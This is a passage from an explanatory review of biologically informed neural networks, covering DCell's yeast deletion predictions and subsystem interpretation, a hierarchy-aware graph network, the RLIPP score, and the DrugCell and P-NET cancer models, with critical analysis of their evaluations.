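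The dissertation *Hierarchical Models of Biological Systems* presents both the ontotype and DCell, which it calls DeepCell, and reports that DCell was more accurate. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the improvement, because DCell replaced the ontotype's counts with learned states and also replaced the random forest with a neural network.

Unlike the ontotype, DCell cannot usefully predict the effect of deleting a gene that was never deleted in the training data. The ontotype could handle such genes because deleting one still changes the counts of familiar terms. DCell has separate weights for each gene. Back-propagation computes the adjustment to a weight by multiplying an error signal by the connection's input, which is always 0 for a gene that is never deleted. The data therefore never adjust that gene's weights, and the penalty on large weights keeps them near zero. As a result,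 DCell predicts almost the same growth for a strain without the gene as for one with it.

### Later models of yeast deletions

Other researchers have since predicted the growth of double mutants with networks that are not wired like a cell. *Predicting and explaining the impact of genetic disruptions and interactions* uses a network with three modules. Two identical modules each process a description of one gene, including how much losing that gene alone harms the cell. The third processes facts about the pair, such as how many steps separate their proteins in a network of physical contacts. This design ensures that the order of the genes makes no difference, which DCell achieves by listing the missing genes in one vector. Even with the single-mutant effects as input, the three-module network predicted genetic interactions only modestly, though reliably, better than a null baseline.

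Kronström, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Neural Network based Hierarchy-Aware Embeddings of Knowledge Graphs*, still used biological hierarchies but dropped the fixed wiring. They started from a knowledge graph, a large set of facts that each link two things by a named relation, such as a gene and the process it is involved in. The graph includes GO annotations, chemicals, reactions, traits of mutant strains, and records of which genes regulate others. The team removed known genetic interactions because many came from the same screen as the growth data.

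A graph neural network works on this structure directly. Each node, such as a gene or a process, starts with a list of numbers. In each layer, the network updates the list by combining it with the lists of the node's neighbours, using different weights for different kinds of relation. After the last layer, the program multiplies the lists for the two deleted genes entry by entry, and a small, fully connected network predicts growth from the result.

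The hierarchy enters through the loss. Kronström and colleagues treat the numbers for each class as the position and size of a box, and they penalise the network if the box for a narrow class sticks out of the box for the broader class that contains it. In one dimension, the penalty is:

max(0, distance between centres + half-width of the narrow box − half-width of the broad box)

For instance, if the broad class covers 0 to 10 and the narrow class covers 8 to 12, their centres are 5 apart and their half-widths are 5 and 2. The penalty is then 5 + 2 − 5 = 2, the length by which the narrow box sticks out of the broad one. Training can leave this penalty in place if breaking the hierarchy improves the network's predictions enough. DCell's training can't break the hierarchy, because it can't add a connection that the hierarchy lacks.

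The team trained and tested the model on 10,085,183 double mutants grown under the same conditions. They split the genes into ten groups and held out each group in turn, testing on pairs within that group and training on pairs drawn from the other nine. They discarded pairs with one gene in the held-out group and one outside it, so no gene in a test pair had appeared in training. If the pairs are spread evenly over the genes, each round trains on 81% of the pairs, tests on 1% and discards 18%.

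Accuracy is given as R², the share of the variation in growth that the predictions account for. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. The first two models in the table use LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

| Model | Mean R² on unseen genes |
|---|---|
| LightGBM with a general-purpose summary of the graph | 0.191 |
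| LightGBM with the recorded traits of each gene's mutants | 0.211 |
| Graph network without hierarchies | 0.348 |
| Graph network with hierarchies as extra links | 0.350 |
| Graph network starting from boxes | 0.360 |
| The same, with a penalty based on how much boxes overlap | 0.368 |
| The same, with the penalty based on distance | 0.377 |

Most of the gain over the simpler models came from the graph network itself, and the hierarchies raised R² by another 0.03. Kronström and colleagues report that the best model's advantage over the versions without a penalty is statistically significant, but their test probably overstates the certainty because it treats the ten rounds as independent, although they share most of their training data. How a model uses a hierarchy can matter as much as whether it has one, since adding the hierarchies as ordinary links made almost no difference.

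The published accuracies of this graph network and DCell can't be used to rank them. The graph network's R² of 0.377 implies a correlation of at least 0.61 between predicted and measured growth, but for genes whose deletions were absent from its training examples. DCell can't make useful predictions for such genes, so its accuracy must have been measured on the easier task of predicting new combinations of deletions that were in its training data. The graph network also has information that DCell lacks. Its most important inputs were the recorded traits of mutants, some of which describe how well a strain grows when a single gene is missing.

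The graph network also predicts values too close to the average. In particular, it overestimates the growth of the sickest double mutants, which are the strains most likely to have strong negative genetic interactions.

Kronström and colleagues then tested 15,095 strains with three deletions, using a model trained only on double mutants. The best version reached an R² of 0.415, slightly higher than for double mutants, but the test was easier because the individual genes had appeared in the training data.

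They also looked for explanations without using hidden units that stand for cell components. For each double mutant, they scored how much each fact about the two deleted genes contributed to the prediction. They then multiplied the scores for facts about one gene by the scores for facts about the other, and added up the products over all the deletions. This gave a ranking of pairs of traits that seem to matter together. Among the pairs involving nutrient use, they chose the highest-ranked one their laboratory could test safely. It linked the use of inositol, a nutrient yeast needs for its membranes, with salt resistance.

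The team took a yeast strain that lacks the gene INO1, and so cannot make its own inositol, and grew it with different amounts of inositol and salt. Extra inositol protected the cells against salt, and the interaction between the two was statistically significant. The result supports the lead, but it comes from a single experiment, and inositol's known role in membranes already made such a link plausible.

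## Reading DCell's subsystems and checking them in the laboratory

To explain a prediction, Kronström and colleagues had to score pairs of facts after training. DCell already has a state for every subsystem, and Ma and colleagues use these states to explain its predictions. They delete genes in the simulation, see which subsystems change state, and propose those subsystems as the reason for the predicted growth. Such an explanation is right only if a subsystem's state follows the condition of the same component in a living cell, so they compared a few states with laboratory measurements.

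### From a deletion to a list of subsystems

A subsystem state has at least 20 values, too many to compare by eye, so the team used principal component analysis to reduce each state to two numbers. The method finds the direction along which the strains differ most, called PC1, and then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining differences, called PC2. Fong (2023), in *Systematic interrogations of biological functions*, a dissertation that reprints the DCell paper, reports that the two components capture more than 75% of the variance. The team then rescaled them so that an unaltered cell scores 0.

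The main example is a yeast strain without the genes PMT1 and IRE1. PMT1 encodes an enzyme that attaches sugars to new proteins, and IRE1 encodes a sensor for badly folded ones. The double mutant grows much worse than expected from the two single deletions. Of DCell's 2,526 subsystems, 243 contain at least one of the two genes. In DCell's simulation, the state of the subsystem for the unfolded protein response fell substantially, while cell wall organisation and other candidates hardly changed. The team therefore attributed the poor growth to the failed response.

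The wiring alone rules out the other 2,283 subsystems, so anyone could get the list of 243 by looking up the two genes in GO. Training adds the size of the change in each subsystem but not its direction. The sign of a principal component is as arbitrary as the sign of a unit, so an outside reference such as growth is needed to decide which end of the scale means "reduced".

DCell's public website lets visitors run such deletions, but on a different network from the one in the paper. The team trained the paper's network on about 3 million strains from a 2010 screen, to allow comparison with earlier methods. The website's network was trained on about 8 million strains from the 2016 update. The laboratory checks apply to the published results, and separately trained networks can differ in their subsystem states.

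### The unfolded protein response

Cells fold and modify many of their proteins in a compartment called the endoplasmic reticulum. When unfolded proteins accumulate there, the cell switches on a set of rescue genes, a reaction called the unfolded protein response. *Potential of a constitutive-UPR and histone deacetylase A-deficient Saccharomyces cerevisiae strain* describes Ire1, the protein that IRE1 encodes, as the sensor that starts this response. Active Ire1 cuts a stretch out of the RNA copy of another gene, HAC1, which allows the cell to make Hac1, the protein that switches on the rescue genes.

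In an experiment published in 2009, other researchers put the gene for a green fluorescent protein under the control of a DNA switch that responds to Hac1, so that a cell glows more brightly when its unfolded protein response is stronger. They measured the glow in more than 60,000 strains with two deletions. Ma and colleagues compared these measurements with the state of the unfolded protein response in DCell. The strain without PMT1 and IRE1 glowed less than an unaltered cell, as the simulation had suggested, and the state in DCell correlated well with the glow across all the relevant strains.

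The glow is a useful check because it doesn't measure growth and DCell wasn't trained on it. For the single strain, though, the result was almost inevitable. *Gcn4p and Novel Upstream Activating Sequences Regulate Targets* explains that the uncut RNA cannot produce Hac1, so a strain without IRE1 should have little Hac1 activity whatever else it lacks. The dim glow also doesn't establish why the strain is sick. The team didn't measure the cell wall, which was the rival explanation, and a weak response could accompany poor growth without causing it. Giving the double mutant a HAC1 gene with the extra stretch already removed would be a more direct test. Such a gene doesn't need Ire1, so growth should recover if the missing response is the cause.

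The correlation across many strains is better evidence. Losing a gene for protein folding can make a cell glow more if it still has IRE1 and HAC1, while losing IRE1 makes it glow less. Both losses can harm growth. If the subsystem's state reflected only this harm, it would change in the same direction in both cases and match the glow poorly in a set with many strains of each kind. Ma and colleagues don't report the two kinds separately, so it is hard to tell how well their set tests this.

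They considered that the glow might correlate with almost any component, because sick cells have many disturbed components. They repeated the comparison for every other subsystem with at least ten measured strains, and found high correlations only for the unfolded protein response and the larger subsystems that contain it. This makes a general effect of sickness less likely. However, a subsystem's state varies only among strains that lack one of its own genes, so an unrelated subsystem stays constant in most of the strains where the glow changes. Some of the specificity therefore comes from GO's annotations, and might appear even if each state were only a count of missing genes.

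### DNA repair and ultraviolet light

The second check concerns DNA repair and uses a slow-growing strain without REV7 and RAD57. REV7 helps the cell copy its DNA past a damaged spot, and RAD57 helps it mend breaks by using an intact copy as a template. In the simulation, losing both genes strongly altered the DNA repair subsystem.

For comparison, the team used a 2013 experiment, co-authored by Ideker, that measured how well strains with two deletions resist ultraviolet light, which damages DNA. They split the strains into two groups by whether their DNA repair state was above or below that of an unaltered cell. They compared the groups with the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the strains by resistance and tests whether one group ranks higher than chance would explain. Fong reports a significant difference between the groups and, among subsystems with at least ten measured strains,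 an association highly specific to DNA repair.

This shows that the state can help separate more resistant strains from less resistant ones, but not that it ranks them correctly, because a strain just below the dividing line counts the same as one far below it. DNA repair is also a broad term, and a good match at that level may hide poor matches for the individual repair processes within it. Resistance to ultraviolet light is also more closely related to growth than the glow is, because resistance and growth both depend on how well cells survive and multiply.

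### Ranking subsystems with RLIPP

To find which subsystems matter most across strains, not just in one, Ma and colleagues devised a score called relative local improvement in predictive power (RLIPP). A subsystem scores highly if its state predicts the phenotype better than the states of its child subsystems do.

They fitted two linear regressions for each subsystem, each of which predicts the genetic interaction score as a weighted sum. The first uses the values of the subsystem's own units, and the second uses the units of all its children together. Both carry a penalty on large weights, whose strength the team tuned by fitting on four-fifths of the data and testing on the rest, five times over. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured scores, which compares the order of the strains rather than the exact values. RLIPP expresses the parent's correlation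 relative to the children's. Pang, Chen and Qin (2024), in *Prediction of anticancer drug sensitivity using an interpretable model*, write the calculation out, and with Spearman correlations it becomes:

RLIPP = (ρ(parent) − ρ(children)) / ρ(children)

If the parent's units give a correlation of 0.45 and the children's units together give 0.36, the score is (0.45 − 0.36) / 0.36 = 0.25, meaning the parent's correlation is 25% higher. If the parent's correlation were only 0.30, the score would be −0.17.

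A positive score can mean that the parent combines its children's values in a way that a weighted sum cannot reproduce. It can also mean that the parent has genes of its own, whose loss cannot affect the children's units. Because the score is relative, it can be high for subsystems that predict almost nothing. An improvement from 0.02 to 0.03 scores 0.5, twice as much as the improvement from 0.36 to 0.45.

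More than 88% of DCell's subsystems had a positive score. The highest-scoring was "negative regulation of cellular macromolecule biosynthesis", a GO term for the mechanisms that hold back the production of large molecules. In DCell's simulations, disrupting this subsystem can strongly increase growth. Subsystems for transport, stress responses, protein modification and the assembly of complexes also scored high.

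The scores were very uneven, with 484 subsystems accounting for 80% of the total. Fong gives this as 21% of subsystems, but 484 is 19% of 2,526, so the percentage presumably refers to a smaller set of about 2,300. The total adds up scores for subsystems that overlap and contain one another, so the 80% is not a share of the variation in growth.

A high RLIPP shows where the trained network gained predictive power, but not necessarily which subsystems the yeast cell depends on, because DCell's loss trains every subsystem to predict the phenotype. Ma and colleagues didn't test the RLIPP ranking in the laboratory.

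Later work uses the same name for different calculations. Pang and colleagues, who predict how cancer cells respond to drugs, compare a parent with the average of its children and use the Pearson correlation, which uses the exact values. The software package cellmaps_vnn pools the children's units, as Ma and colleagues did, but divides one correlation by the other without subtracting 1. It also fits its regressions to the network's own predictions rather than the measured responses, so a subsystem can score well by matching predictions that are wrong.

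The table applies each formula to a parent with two children. The children reach correlations of 0.30 and 0.20 separately and 0.36 together. For simplicity, all three rows use the same correlations, and "average" means the average of 0.30 and 0.20.

| Calculation | Parent reaches 0.45 | Parent only adds up its children and reaches 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues: children together | 0.25 | 0 |
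| Pang and colleagues: average child | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| cellmaps_vnn: plain ratio | 1.25 | 1.00 |

With the average, a parent scores well just for combining its children's information, and the effect is largest for parents with many weak children. Under the original definition, the same parent counts as adding nothing.

### Boolean logic between parents and children

Ma and colleagues also looked for simple rules that connect a parent's state to the states of two of its children. They classed each state as normal or disrupted by comparing its PC1 with the value in an unaltered cell. For each of the four combinations of child states, the rule gives the parent state found in most strains with that combination. For instance, if the parent is normal in 80% of the strains in which only the second child is disrupted, the rule for that combination is "normal". They rejected cases in which any combination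 had fewer than four strains, and ignored rules in which the parent never changes or follows one child.

The team's main example is the mitochondrial respiratory chain, which passes electrons through a series of complexes, including complexes III and IV. They simulated deletions in either complex or both, such as the loss of CYT1 from complex III and COX7 from complex IV.

| Complex III | Complex IV | Respiratory chain |
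|---|---|---|
| normal | normal | normal |
| disrupted | normal | decreased |
| normal | disrupted | decreased |
| disrupted | disrupted | decreased |

This is the truth table of a logical AND, in which the output is normal only if both inputs are. It makes biological sense because the electrons need both complexes. Ma and colleagues found that 1,119 subsystems, or 44%, followed a logical rule of this kind at least in part. AND was the most common rule, and some subsystems followed OR, in which the parent stays normal as long as either child does.

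Classifying states only as normal or disrupted makes AND gates easy to find. In the toy network from the chapter on wiring, the root's value is 0.97 in an unaltered cell, 0.46 when gene A or gene C is lost, and −0.77 when both are lost. If every value below 0.97 counts as decreased, the root is an AND gate, even though its two subsystems act as backups for each other. The genetic interaction lies in the further fall from 0.46 to −0.77, which the truth table leaves out. A plain weighted sum of the children's states would often give the same table, so an AND gate shows little more than that damage to either child affects the parent. An OR gate is more informative because the parent has to stay normal despite damage to one child.

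The team also found cases of XOR, in which the parent is normal only if exactly one child is, and of "A but not B". Both rules make the parent disrupted when both children are normal, but in an unaltered cell all three are normal by definition. These rules presumably come from strains with damage elsewhere in the parent, such as in a third child, so they do not describe the two named children alone.

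### Subsystems that GO lacks

The version of DCell wired with CliXO contains groups of genes that no curator has named. Only 37% of subsystems overlap between CliXO and GO. Ma and colleagues could not find 236 of the CliXO subsystems with high RLIPP scores in GO or elsewhere in the literature, and they describe two of these in detail.

CliXO:10651 has 154 genes and ranked among the ten most important subsystems. It joins a group for actin filaments, which are part of the cell's internal skeleton, to a group that regulates ions such as iron. In the simulation, its state was roughly the logical AND of the two groups' states. Physical contacts among its proteins are nine times as common as expected, and contacts between the two groups are five times as common (p = 0.00029). CliXO formed the subsystem because of these contacts, so they aren't independent evidence that it is real. Earlier reports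 that ion balance affects oxidative stress, which disrupts actin, make a connection plausible, but the team had no measurement to compare with the subsystem's state.

The evidence for CliXO:10582 is better. Its 71 genes include parts of three known DNA repair subsystems, and the team compared its state with the same ultraviolet data as before. Strains in which its state was above that of an unaltered cell again differed significantly in ultraviolet resistance from strains in which it was below. The association was stronger than for any of its child subsystems, which supports grouping them, and stronger than for any other CliXO subsystem with enough data. But if the team chose this subsystem because its association was the strongest, chance may explain some of its lead, and finding out how much would require a second set of measurements.

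Fong also reports that a weighted sum of the three children's states approximates the state of CliXO:10582. This is hard to reconcile with a high RLIPP, because a linear regression on the children's units can already include any such sum. A parent that was exactly a weighted sum of its children could therefore not predict better than they do. Any improvement must come from what the approximation omits, such as PC2 or genes attached directly to the parent.

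Eight of the 71 genes had no known role in DNA repair. Their proteins bind to known repair proteins, and strains lacking these genes are sensitive to ultraviolet light. Ma and colleagues present this as a strong case for further study, but they did no new experiments on the eight genes.

### How far the checks reach

Ma and colleagues conclude that growth data and the hierarchy together were enough for the subsystems to learn biologically correct functions. They tested this directly for three subsystems: the unfolded protein response, DNA repair and CliXO:10582. The first two are less than 0.1% of the subsystems in the GO version. All the measurements came from two earlier experiments, so the checks could cover only processes already measured in many double mutants.

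The two GO checks also differ in method. For the unfolded protein response, the team calculated a correlation using PC2 from a network trained on genetic interactions. For DNA repair, they compared two classes of strains using PC1 from a network trained on growth. They don't explain these choices. Two components and two phenotypes give four ways to test each subsystem. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false match, the chance of at least one would be about 19%. Nothing indicates that the team tried all four and kept the best, but choosing the test in advance would have ruled that out.

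A subsystem's state could also match a measurement only because both are related to growth. Suppose that, among the strains tested, the state has a correlation of 0.8 with growth, and the real activity of the component has a correlation of 0.6. If growth is the only link between the state and the activity, their expected correlation is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. This could be mistaken for a successful check, even though the state contains no information about the component beyond the component's relation to growth.

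The partial correlation, which removes the part that growth accounts for, can tell the two situations apart:

(r(state, activity) − r(state, growth) × r(activity, growth)) / √[(1 − r(state, growth)²) × (1 − r(activity, growth)²)]

In the example, it is (0.48 − 0.48) / 0.48 = 0. If the correlation between the state and the activity were 0.70 instead, it would be (0.70 − 0.48) / 0.48 = 0.46, and the state would contain information about the component that growth doesn't provide. Ma and colleagues report no such calculation. The risk seems greater for DNA repair, because strains that grow poorly may also tolerate ultraviolet light poorly. It seems smaller for the unfolded protein response, whose activity can rise or fall in a sick cell. A comparison with the ontotype would also help. If the number of missing repair genes predicted resistance to ultraviolet light as well as DCell's state did,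 the match would come more from GO than from training.

Newer experiments could test many more subsystems at once. Fong suggests replacing the single Hac1 reporter with measurements of gene activity across the whole cell, which researchers can now collect after disabling thousands of genes one by one. He proposes supplying these data during training, so that the network learns to predict gene activity as well as growth. Measurements used in training could not also serve as an independent check, so researchers would have to hold some back, preferably for whole subsystems.

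## Models of human cancer cells

DCell learned from millions of yeast strains, each with one or two deletions that researchers had chosen. Each tumour, by contrast, has its own set of mutations, often dozens of them, and researchers cannot obtain the missing combinations on demand. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* (Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues, 2023) describes a tension between small groups of patients and the growing number of features available for each patient. The phenotype also differs, because a tumour's response to treatment depends on the drug as well as the cell.

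*Predicting Drug Response and Synergy Using a Deep Learning Model* (Kuenzi, Park and colleagues, 2020) presented DrugCell, which predicts how strongly a drug harms cancer cells. NeST-VNN, the later network that reuses DCell's formula, predicts the response to one drug at a time. Both learn from cell lines, which are populations of tumour cells that keep growing in the laboratory. *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) introduced P-NET, which distinguishes primary prostate tumours from advanced ones.

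| Model | Source of the hierarchy | Subsystems | Genotypes in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCell | GO | 2,526 | about 3 million yeast strains |
| DrugCell | GO, biological processes only | 2,086 | 1,235 cell lines |
| P-NET | Reactome | 3,007 | 1,013 tumours |
| NeST-VNN for palbociclib | NeST | 131 | 947 cell lines |

### DrugCell's two branches

DrugCell has two branches, a visible neural network for the cell and an ordinary neural network for the drug. The cell branch takes one value for each of 3,008 genes, the 15% of GO-annotated genes that mutate most often in cancer. The value is 1 if the cell line has a mutation that alters the gene's protein and 0 otherwise. Like the counts for natural yeast isolates, it doesn't show what the mutation does to the protein.

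Kuenzi and colleagues kept a GO process if it contained at least ten of these genes and at least 30 more than any of its child processes. They attached the children of discarded processes to the next process above them, and limited the depth of the hierarchy. Each subsystem has six units, compared with at least 20 in DCell. The team tried 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 units, and six gave the most accurate predictions.

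A typical cell line has mutations in 73 of the 3,008 genes. If mutations were spread evenly across the genes, a subsystem with ten genes would have at least one mutated gene in about 22% of cell lines, and a subsystem with 100 genes in about 91%. In yeast, the wiring alone ruled out nine-tenths of the subsystems as explanations for a double mutant's poor growth. It rules out much less in a tumour cell, because most of the larger subsystems contain a mutation, so any explanation depends more heavily on the trained weights.

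The drug branch starts from a Morgan fingerprint, a list of 2,048 ones and zeros that describes a molecule's structure. Software breaks the molecule into small fragments around each atom, assigns each fragment a position in the list, and sets that position to 1. The average drug's fingerprint has 81 ones. Different fragments can share a position, so a fingerprint doesn't always correspond to a unique structure. Three fully connected layers of 100, 50 and 6 units then reduce the list to six numbers.

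The two branches meet only at the top, where the network joins the values of the six units at the root of the cell hierarchy to the six values from the drug branch. These 12 values feed a layer of six units, which feeds a single output, the predicted response.

No connection leads from the drug to the cell hierarchy in DrugCell, so a cell line's subsystem states are the same for all 684 drugs. For example, the MAPK subsystem, which represents a chain of growth signals, has the same state whether the drug blocks that chain or acts on the cell's skeleton. The subsystem states therefore describe the untreated cell, and DrugCell doesn't simulate what a drug does to each subsystem. All the model's information about a cell's genes must also pass through the six numbers at the root, whichever drug is the input.

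### How accurate DrugCell is

The training data came from two public screens, the Cancer Therapeutics Response Portal and the Genomics of Drug Sensitivity in Cancer. Both expose cell lines to a range of drug doses and measure how many cells survive. Kuenzi and colleagues summarised each of the 509,294 experiments as the area under the survival curve, scaled so that 0 means complete killing and 1 means no effect.

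Across all pairs of cell line and drug, predicted and measured responses had a Spearman correlation of 0.80. Much of this correlation could come from differences between drugs. If one drug kills nearly every cell line and another kills almost none, a model that predicted only each drug's average response would rank most pairs correctly, but it would not help in choosing patients for a particular drug.

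The correlation within each drug is more relevant to that choice. Its median was 0.37, and it ranged from −0.29 to 0.83, with 30% of drugs above 0.5. Elastic net, a linear regression with penalties on its weights, had a median of 0.35. The difference is statistically significant but small. Noise in the data limits any model, since measurements of the same pair in the two screens had a correlation of only 0.5.

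Kuenzi and colleagues also tested whether DrugCell was just recognising the tissue a cell line came from. A network given only the drug's structure and a tissue label had a median of 0.18. However, they describe that label in their methods as a single bit, which can separate only two groups of tissues. If that description is right, a network given a full tissue label might have done better.

All these figures come from a random split of the pairs, so the cell line and the drug in a test pair each usually appear in other pairs in the training set. The accuracies therefore apply to new combinations of cell lines and drugs already used in training, which are easier to predict than the response of a new patient's tumour.

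DrugCell was not significantly more accurate than a control network of the same size. The paper's main text calls this control a conventional black box, but the methods describe a network with DrugCell's hierarchy and randomly shuffled gene assignments. In that network, the "DNA repair" units would receive data on mutations in an arbitrary set of genes. Accuracy alone therefore gives no reason to think that DrugCell's units do what their labels suggest.

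Pang and colleagues later added gene activity and gene copy number to the inputs, and report that their network, DrugGene, is more accurate than DrugCell on the same test set. DrugGene has the same 2,086 GO processes as DrugCell but uses only 8,969 pairs of cell line and drug. They substituted an average where a type of genetic data was missing, so some of the added input contains no new information about the cell.

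### Do the states match protein measurements?

Kuenzi and colleagues compared subsystem states with protein measurements from 899 cell lines. The measurements came from reverse-phase protein arrays, which use antibodies to estimate the amounts of selected proteins and their phosphorylated forms. Phosphorylation attaches a phosphate group to a protein, which often switches the protein on or off. The team defined each subsystem's activity as the sum of the signals from all its measured proteins, then trained a random forest to predict this activity from the subsystem's state.

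This is the only experiment on DrugCell that directly tests the role of the hidden units. The team reports that the states of most subsystems matched their measured activity well. For example, the state of "regulation of MAPK cascade" correlated with phosphorylation of ERK1 and ERK2, the last proteins in that cascade. As a control, the team tried to predict the activity of random gene sets of the same size.

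The comparison is looser than the one with the Hac1 reporter in yeast. The arrays cover only about 200 proteins, so few represent any one subsystem. A simple sum also counts a phosphate group that activates a protein the same as one that shuts it down. Because the forest can combine all six values in any way that works, accurate prediction shows only that the state contains information related to the proteins, which would also be true of a state that distinguished lung from blood cancers. A useful further control would be to predict MAPK activity from the states of unrelated subsystems, as Ma and colleagues did for the yeast reporter.

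### From ranked subsystems to experiments

For most of their experiments, Kuenzi and colleagues ranked a drug's subsystems by RLIPP and looked for ways to disturb the highest-ranked ones. They used the plain ratio of the parent's correlation to the children's, and report that 1,467 subsystems score above 10 for at least one drug, which they call relatively high importance. A correlation can't exceed 1, so a ratio above 10 requires the children's correlation to be below 0.1. In that range, RLIPP can be high for subsystems that predict almost nothing. Samal, Loers and colleagues (2022) raise the same objection to DrugCell's ranking in *Opportunities and challenges in interpretable deep learning for drug sensitivity prediction*.

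For paclitaxel, which interferes with cell division, the highest-scoring subsystem was "response to cAMP", a signalling molecule. Several others in the top group involved glucose. The team inferred that disturbing the cell's sugar metabolism might strengthen the drug. In one lung cancer cell line, paclitaxel together with 2-deoxyglucose, which blocks the breakdown of sugar, killed more cells than either compound alone. This supports the team's idea, but two harmful compounds would also kill more cells together than either alone if they acted independently. The second-ranked subsystem regulates the tagging of proteins for destruction. When the team used bortezomib to block the destruction of tagged proteins, bortezomib and paclitaxel weakened each other. A high rank evidently doesn't indicate whether disturbing a subsystem will help or hinder treatment.

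A larger experiment used CRISPR, a method for disabling chosen genes. In a breast cancer cell line, the team disabled a drug's target together with one of 176 cancer-related genes. They compared genes from the drug's top five subsystems with genes from low-ranked subsystems.

| Drug | Gene disabled in place of treatment | Effect of genes from top subsystems |
|---|---|---|
| Trametinib | MEK1 | significantly more cell death |
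| Olaparib | PARP1 | significantly more cell death |
| Nutlin-3 | TP53 | no significant difference |

Kuenzi and colleagues expected the last result, because nutlin-3 activates the protein made by TP53, and disabling the gene does the opposite. In that case, the experiment could not have tested the nutlin-3 ranking. The other two results support the choice of genes but don't test whether those genes act through the named process. Kuenzi and colleagues also describe some of the names as misleading. One of the top subsystems for trametinib was "labyrinthine development", a term from the growth of the placenta, but it contained genes of the MAPK chain, which trametinib blocks. To address this, they suggest inferring hierarchies from data.

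### Predicted drug combinations

Two drugs are synergistic if they do more together than expected from their separate effects. In one theory, synergy arises when the drugs block separate pathways to the same essential function. If so, a subsystem that influences the response to one drug is a good target for a second. To test this, Kuenzi and colleagues used published results for pairs of 25 drugs across 39 cell lines. They took each drug's top five subsystems and looked for drugs that target a gene in any of them, which gave 75 pairs that should be synergistic. The same search with the bottom five subsystems gave 70 pairs that should not be.

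The first set had significantly higher synergy scores than either the second set or the remaining pairs. DrugCell wasn't trained on any data on drug combinations, so this is a real test of the predictions derived from the ranking. But it doesn't show whether the hierarchy matters. Established drug targets belong to heavily studied pathways, and choosing among those pathways might be enough to find synergistic pairs. A ranking from a network with shuffled genes would show how many pairs can be found that way.

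The team's main example is etoposide, a drug that damages DNA. The top subsystems included two growth-signalling pathways, PI3K and ERK. Drugs that block these pathways were synergistic with etoposide in most cell lines, but bortezomib, whose target was not in a top subsystem, was not. The team also used CRISPR to disable etoposide's target, TOP2, in a lung cancer cell line. Also disabling a gene in the PI3K or ERK pathway reduced survival further. The control gene APC, from a subsystem that did not rank highly, did not show this pattern.

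Kuenzi and colleagues then approximated the etoposide model by a logical rule based on mutations in six genes. Each gene alone was a weak marker, with an odds ratio below 2. This ratio is the odds that a cell line with the marker is sensitive to the drug, divided by the odds for a cell line without it. The six-gene rule had an odds ratio of 7.8, and the full model had one of 14.3. The team chose the cut-off between "sensitive" and "resistant" to give the best result on the same cell lines, which probably makes the model's odds ratio somewhat too high.

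### Mice and patients

In a test closer to clinical use, DrugCell predicted how xenografts, human tumours growing in mice, would respond to single drugs, based on each tumour's mutations. Tumours it classed as sensitive took a median of 2.19 months to progress, compared with 1.58 months for the others. The cutoff was the median prediction over all tumours and drugs, so generally effective drugs could be classed mostly as sensitive. The difference would then partly reflect the drug instead of its match with the tumour.

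The team could evaluate only 13 drug pairs in mice. DrugCell's ranking separated the effective pairs from the ineffective ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.75. This is the probability that a randomly chosen effective pair ranks above a randomly chosen ineffective one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The patient data covered 221 people with metastatic breast cancer in the GENIE registry, which links tumour mutations to treatment records. All had received everolimus, ribociclib or both. Patients whom DrugCell classed as sensitive lived for a median of 48.2 months, the others for 33.6 months (p = 0.018). This tests the predictions in patients, but the same difference would appear if DrugCell had picked out tumours with a better outlook under any treatment. The comparison may also be biased because patients who received both drugs had two chances to count as sensitive, and those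 who live longer have more time to receive both.

DrugCell's developers did not claim it was ready for use. In Technology Networks' *AI Platform Matches Tumor to Most Effective Drug Combo*, Jisoo Park said 1,200 cell lines don't represent the full variety of cancer. She hoped to add DrugCell to clinical studies and test it prospectively, which means recording its predictions before the outcomes are known.

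### P-NET and prostate cancer

P-NET uses data directly from patients' tumours. Each gene has three inputs: whether it is mutated, whether the tumour has many extra copies of it, and whether the tumour has lost it. One unit per gene combines the three. Five layers of Reactome pathways follow the gene layer, from narrow to broad, with one unit per pathway. The network has about 71,000 weights, whereas a fully connected network with the same units would have more than 270 million.

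Each layer also has an output that estimates the probability of advanced cancer from that layer alone. P-NET's final prediction is the average of these six outputs, one from the gene layer and five from the pathway layers. Unlike DCell's extra readouts, these outputs contribute to the final prediction, so some information can get there from the genes without passing through any pathway. For example, if the gene layer's output is 0.9 and each pathway layer's output is 0.5, the final probability is about 0.57, and the increase above 0.5 comes entirely from the gene layer's output.

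The data covered 680 primary tumours and 333 castration-resistant ones, which continue to grow despite treatment that suppresses male hormones. On held-out tumours, P-NET had an area under the ROC curve of 0.93 and classified 83% correctly, compared with about 67% for always answering "primary". It did better than logistic regression, decision trees and support vector machines. It also had a higher average score than a dense network with the same number of weights, and the advantage was statistically significant for training sets of up to 500 tumours. This suggests that restricted wiring helps most when data are scarce, but showing that the wiring has to be biologically correct would require a comparison with random wiring.

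P-NET correctly classified 73% of primary tumours and 80% of metastatic ones in two separate groups of patients. *Simulation and empirical evaluation of biologically-informed neural network performance*, a later paper from the same research group, cites a reusability study that supported P-NET's usability and robustness.

These tests measure how well P-NET recognises a tumour's present state, which doctors usually know already. A more useful result is that patients whose primary tumours P-NET had wrongly classed as advanced were more likely to have a biochemical recurrence, in which a blood marker indicates that the cancer has returned (p = 0.00008). The model may therefore detect dangerous features before the cancer spreads. Both kinds of test evaluate only the model's predictions, so they do not show what its pathway units compute.

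### How P-NET ranks genes and pathways

Elmarakeby and colleagues ranked the units with DeepLIFT, a method that compares the output for a tumour with the output for a reference input and divides the difference among the units of each layer. For example, if the output is 0.8 for the tumour and 0.3 for the reference, the shares in each layer must add up to 0.5. A layer with three units might have shares of 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1.

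The team scored each unit by adding up its shares over all test tumours and taking the absolute value of the sum. A unit that raises the prediction for some tumours and lowers it for others can therefore score close to zero, even if it matters for each tumour.

Genes that belong to many pathways tend to get high scores simply because they have many connections. To correct for this, the team divided a unit's score by its number of connections, but only when that number was more than five standard deviations above the average. As a result, scores drop sharply just above the cut-off. With a cut-off of 50 connections, a unit with 50 connections and a raw score of 5 keeps that score, while a unit with 51 connections and the same raw score drops to about 0.1.

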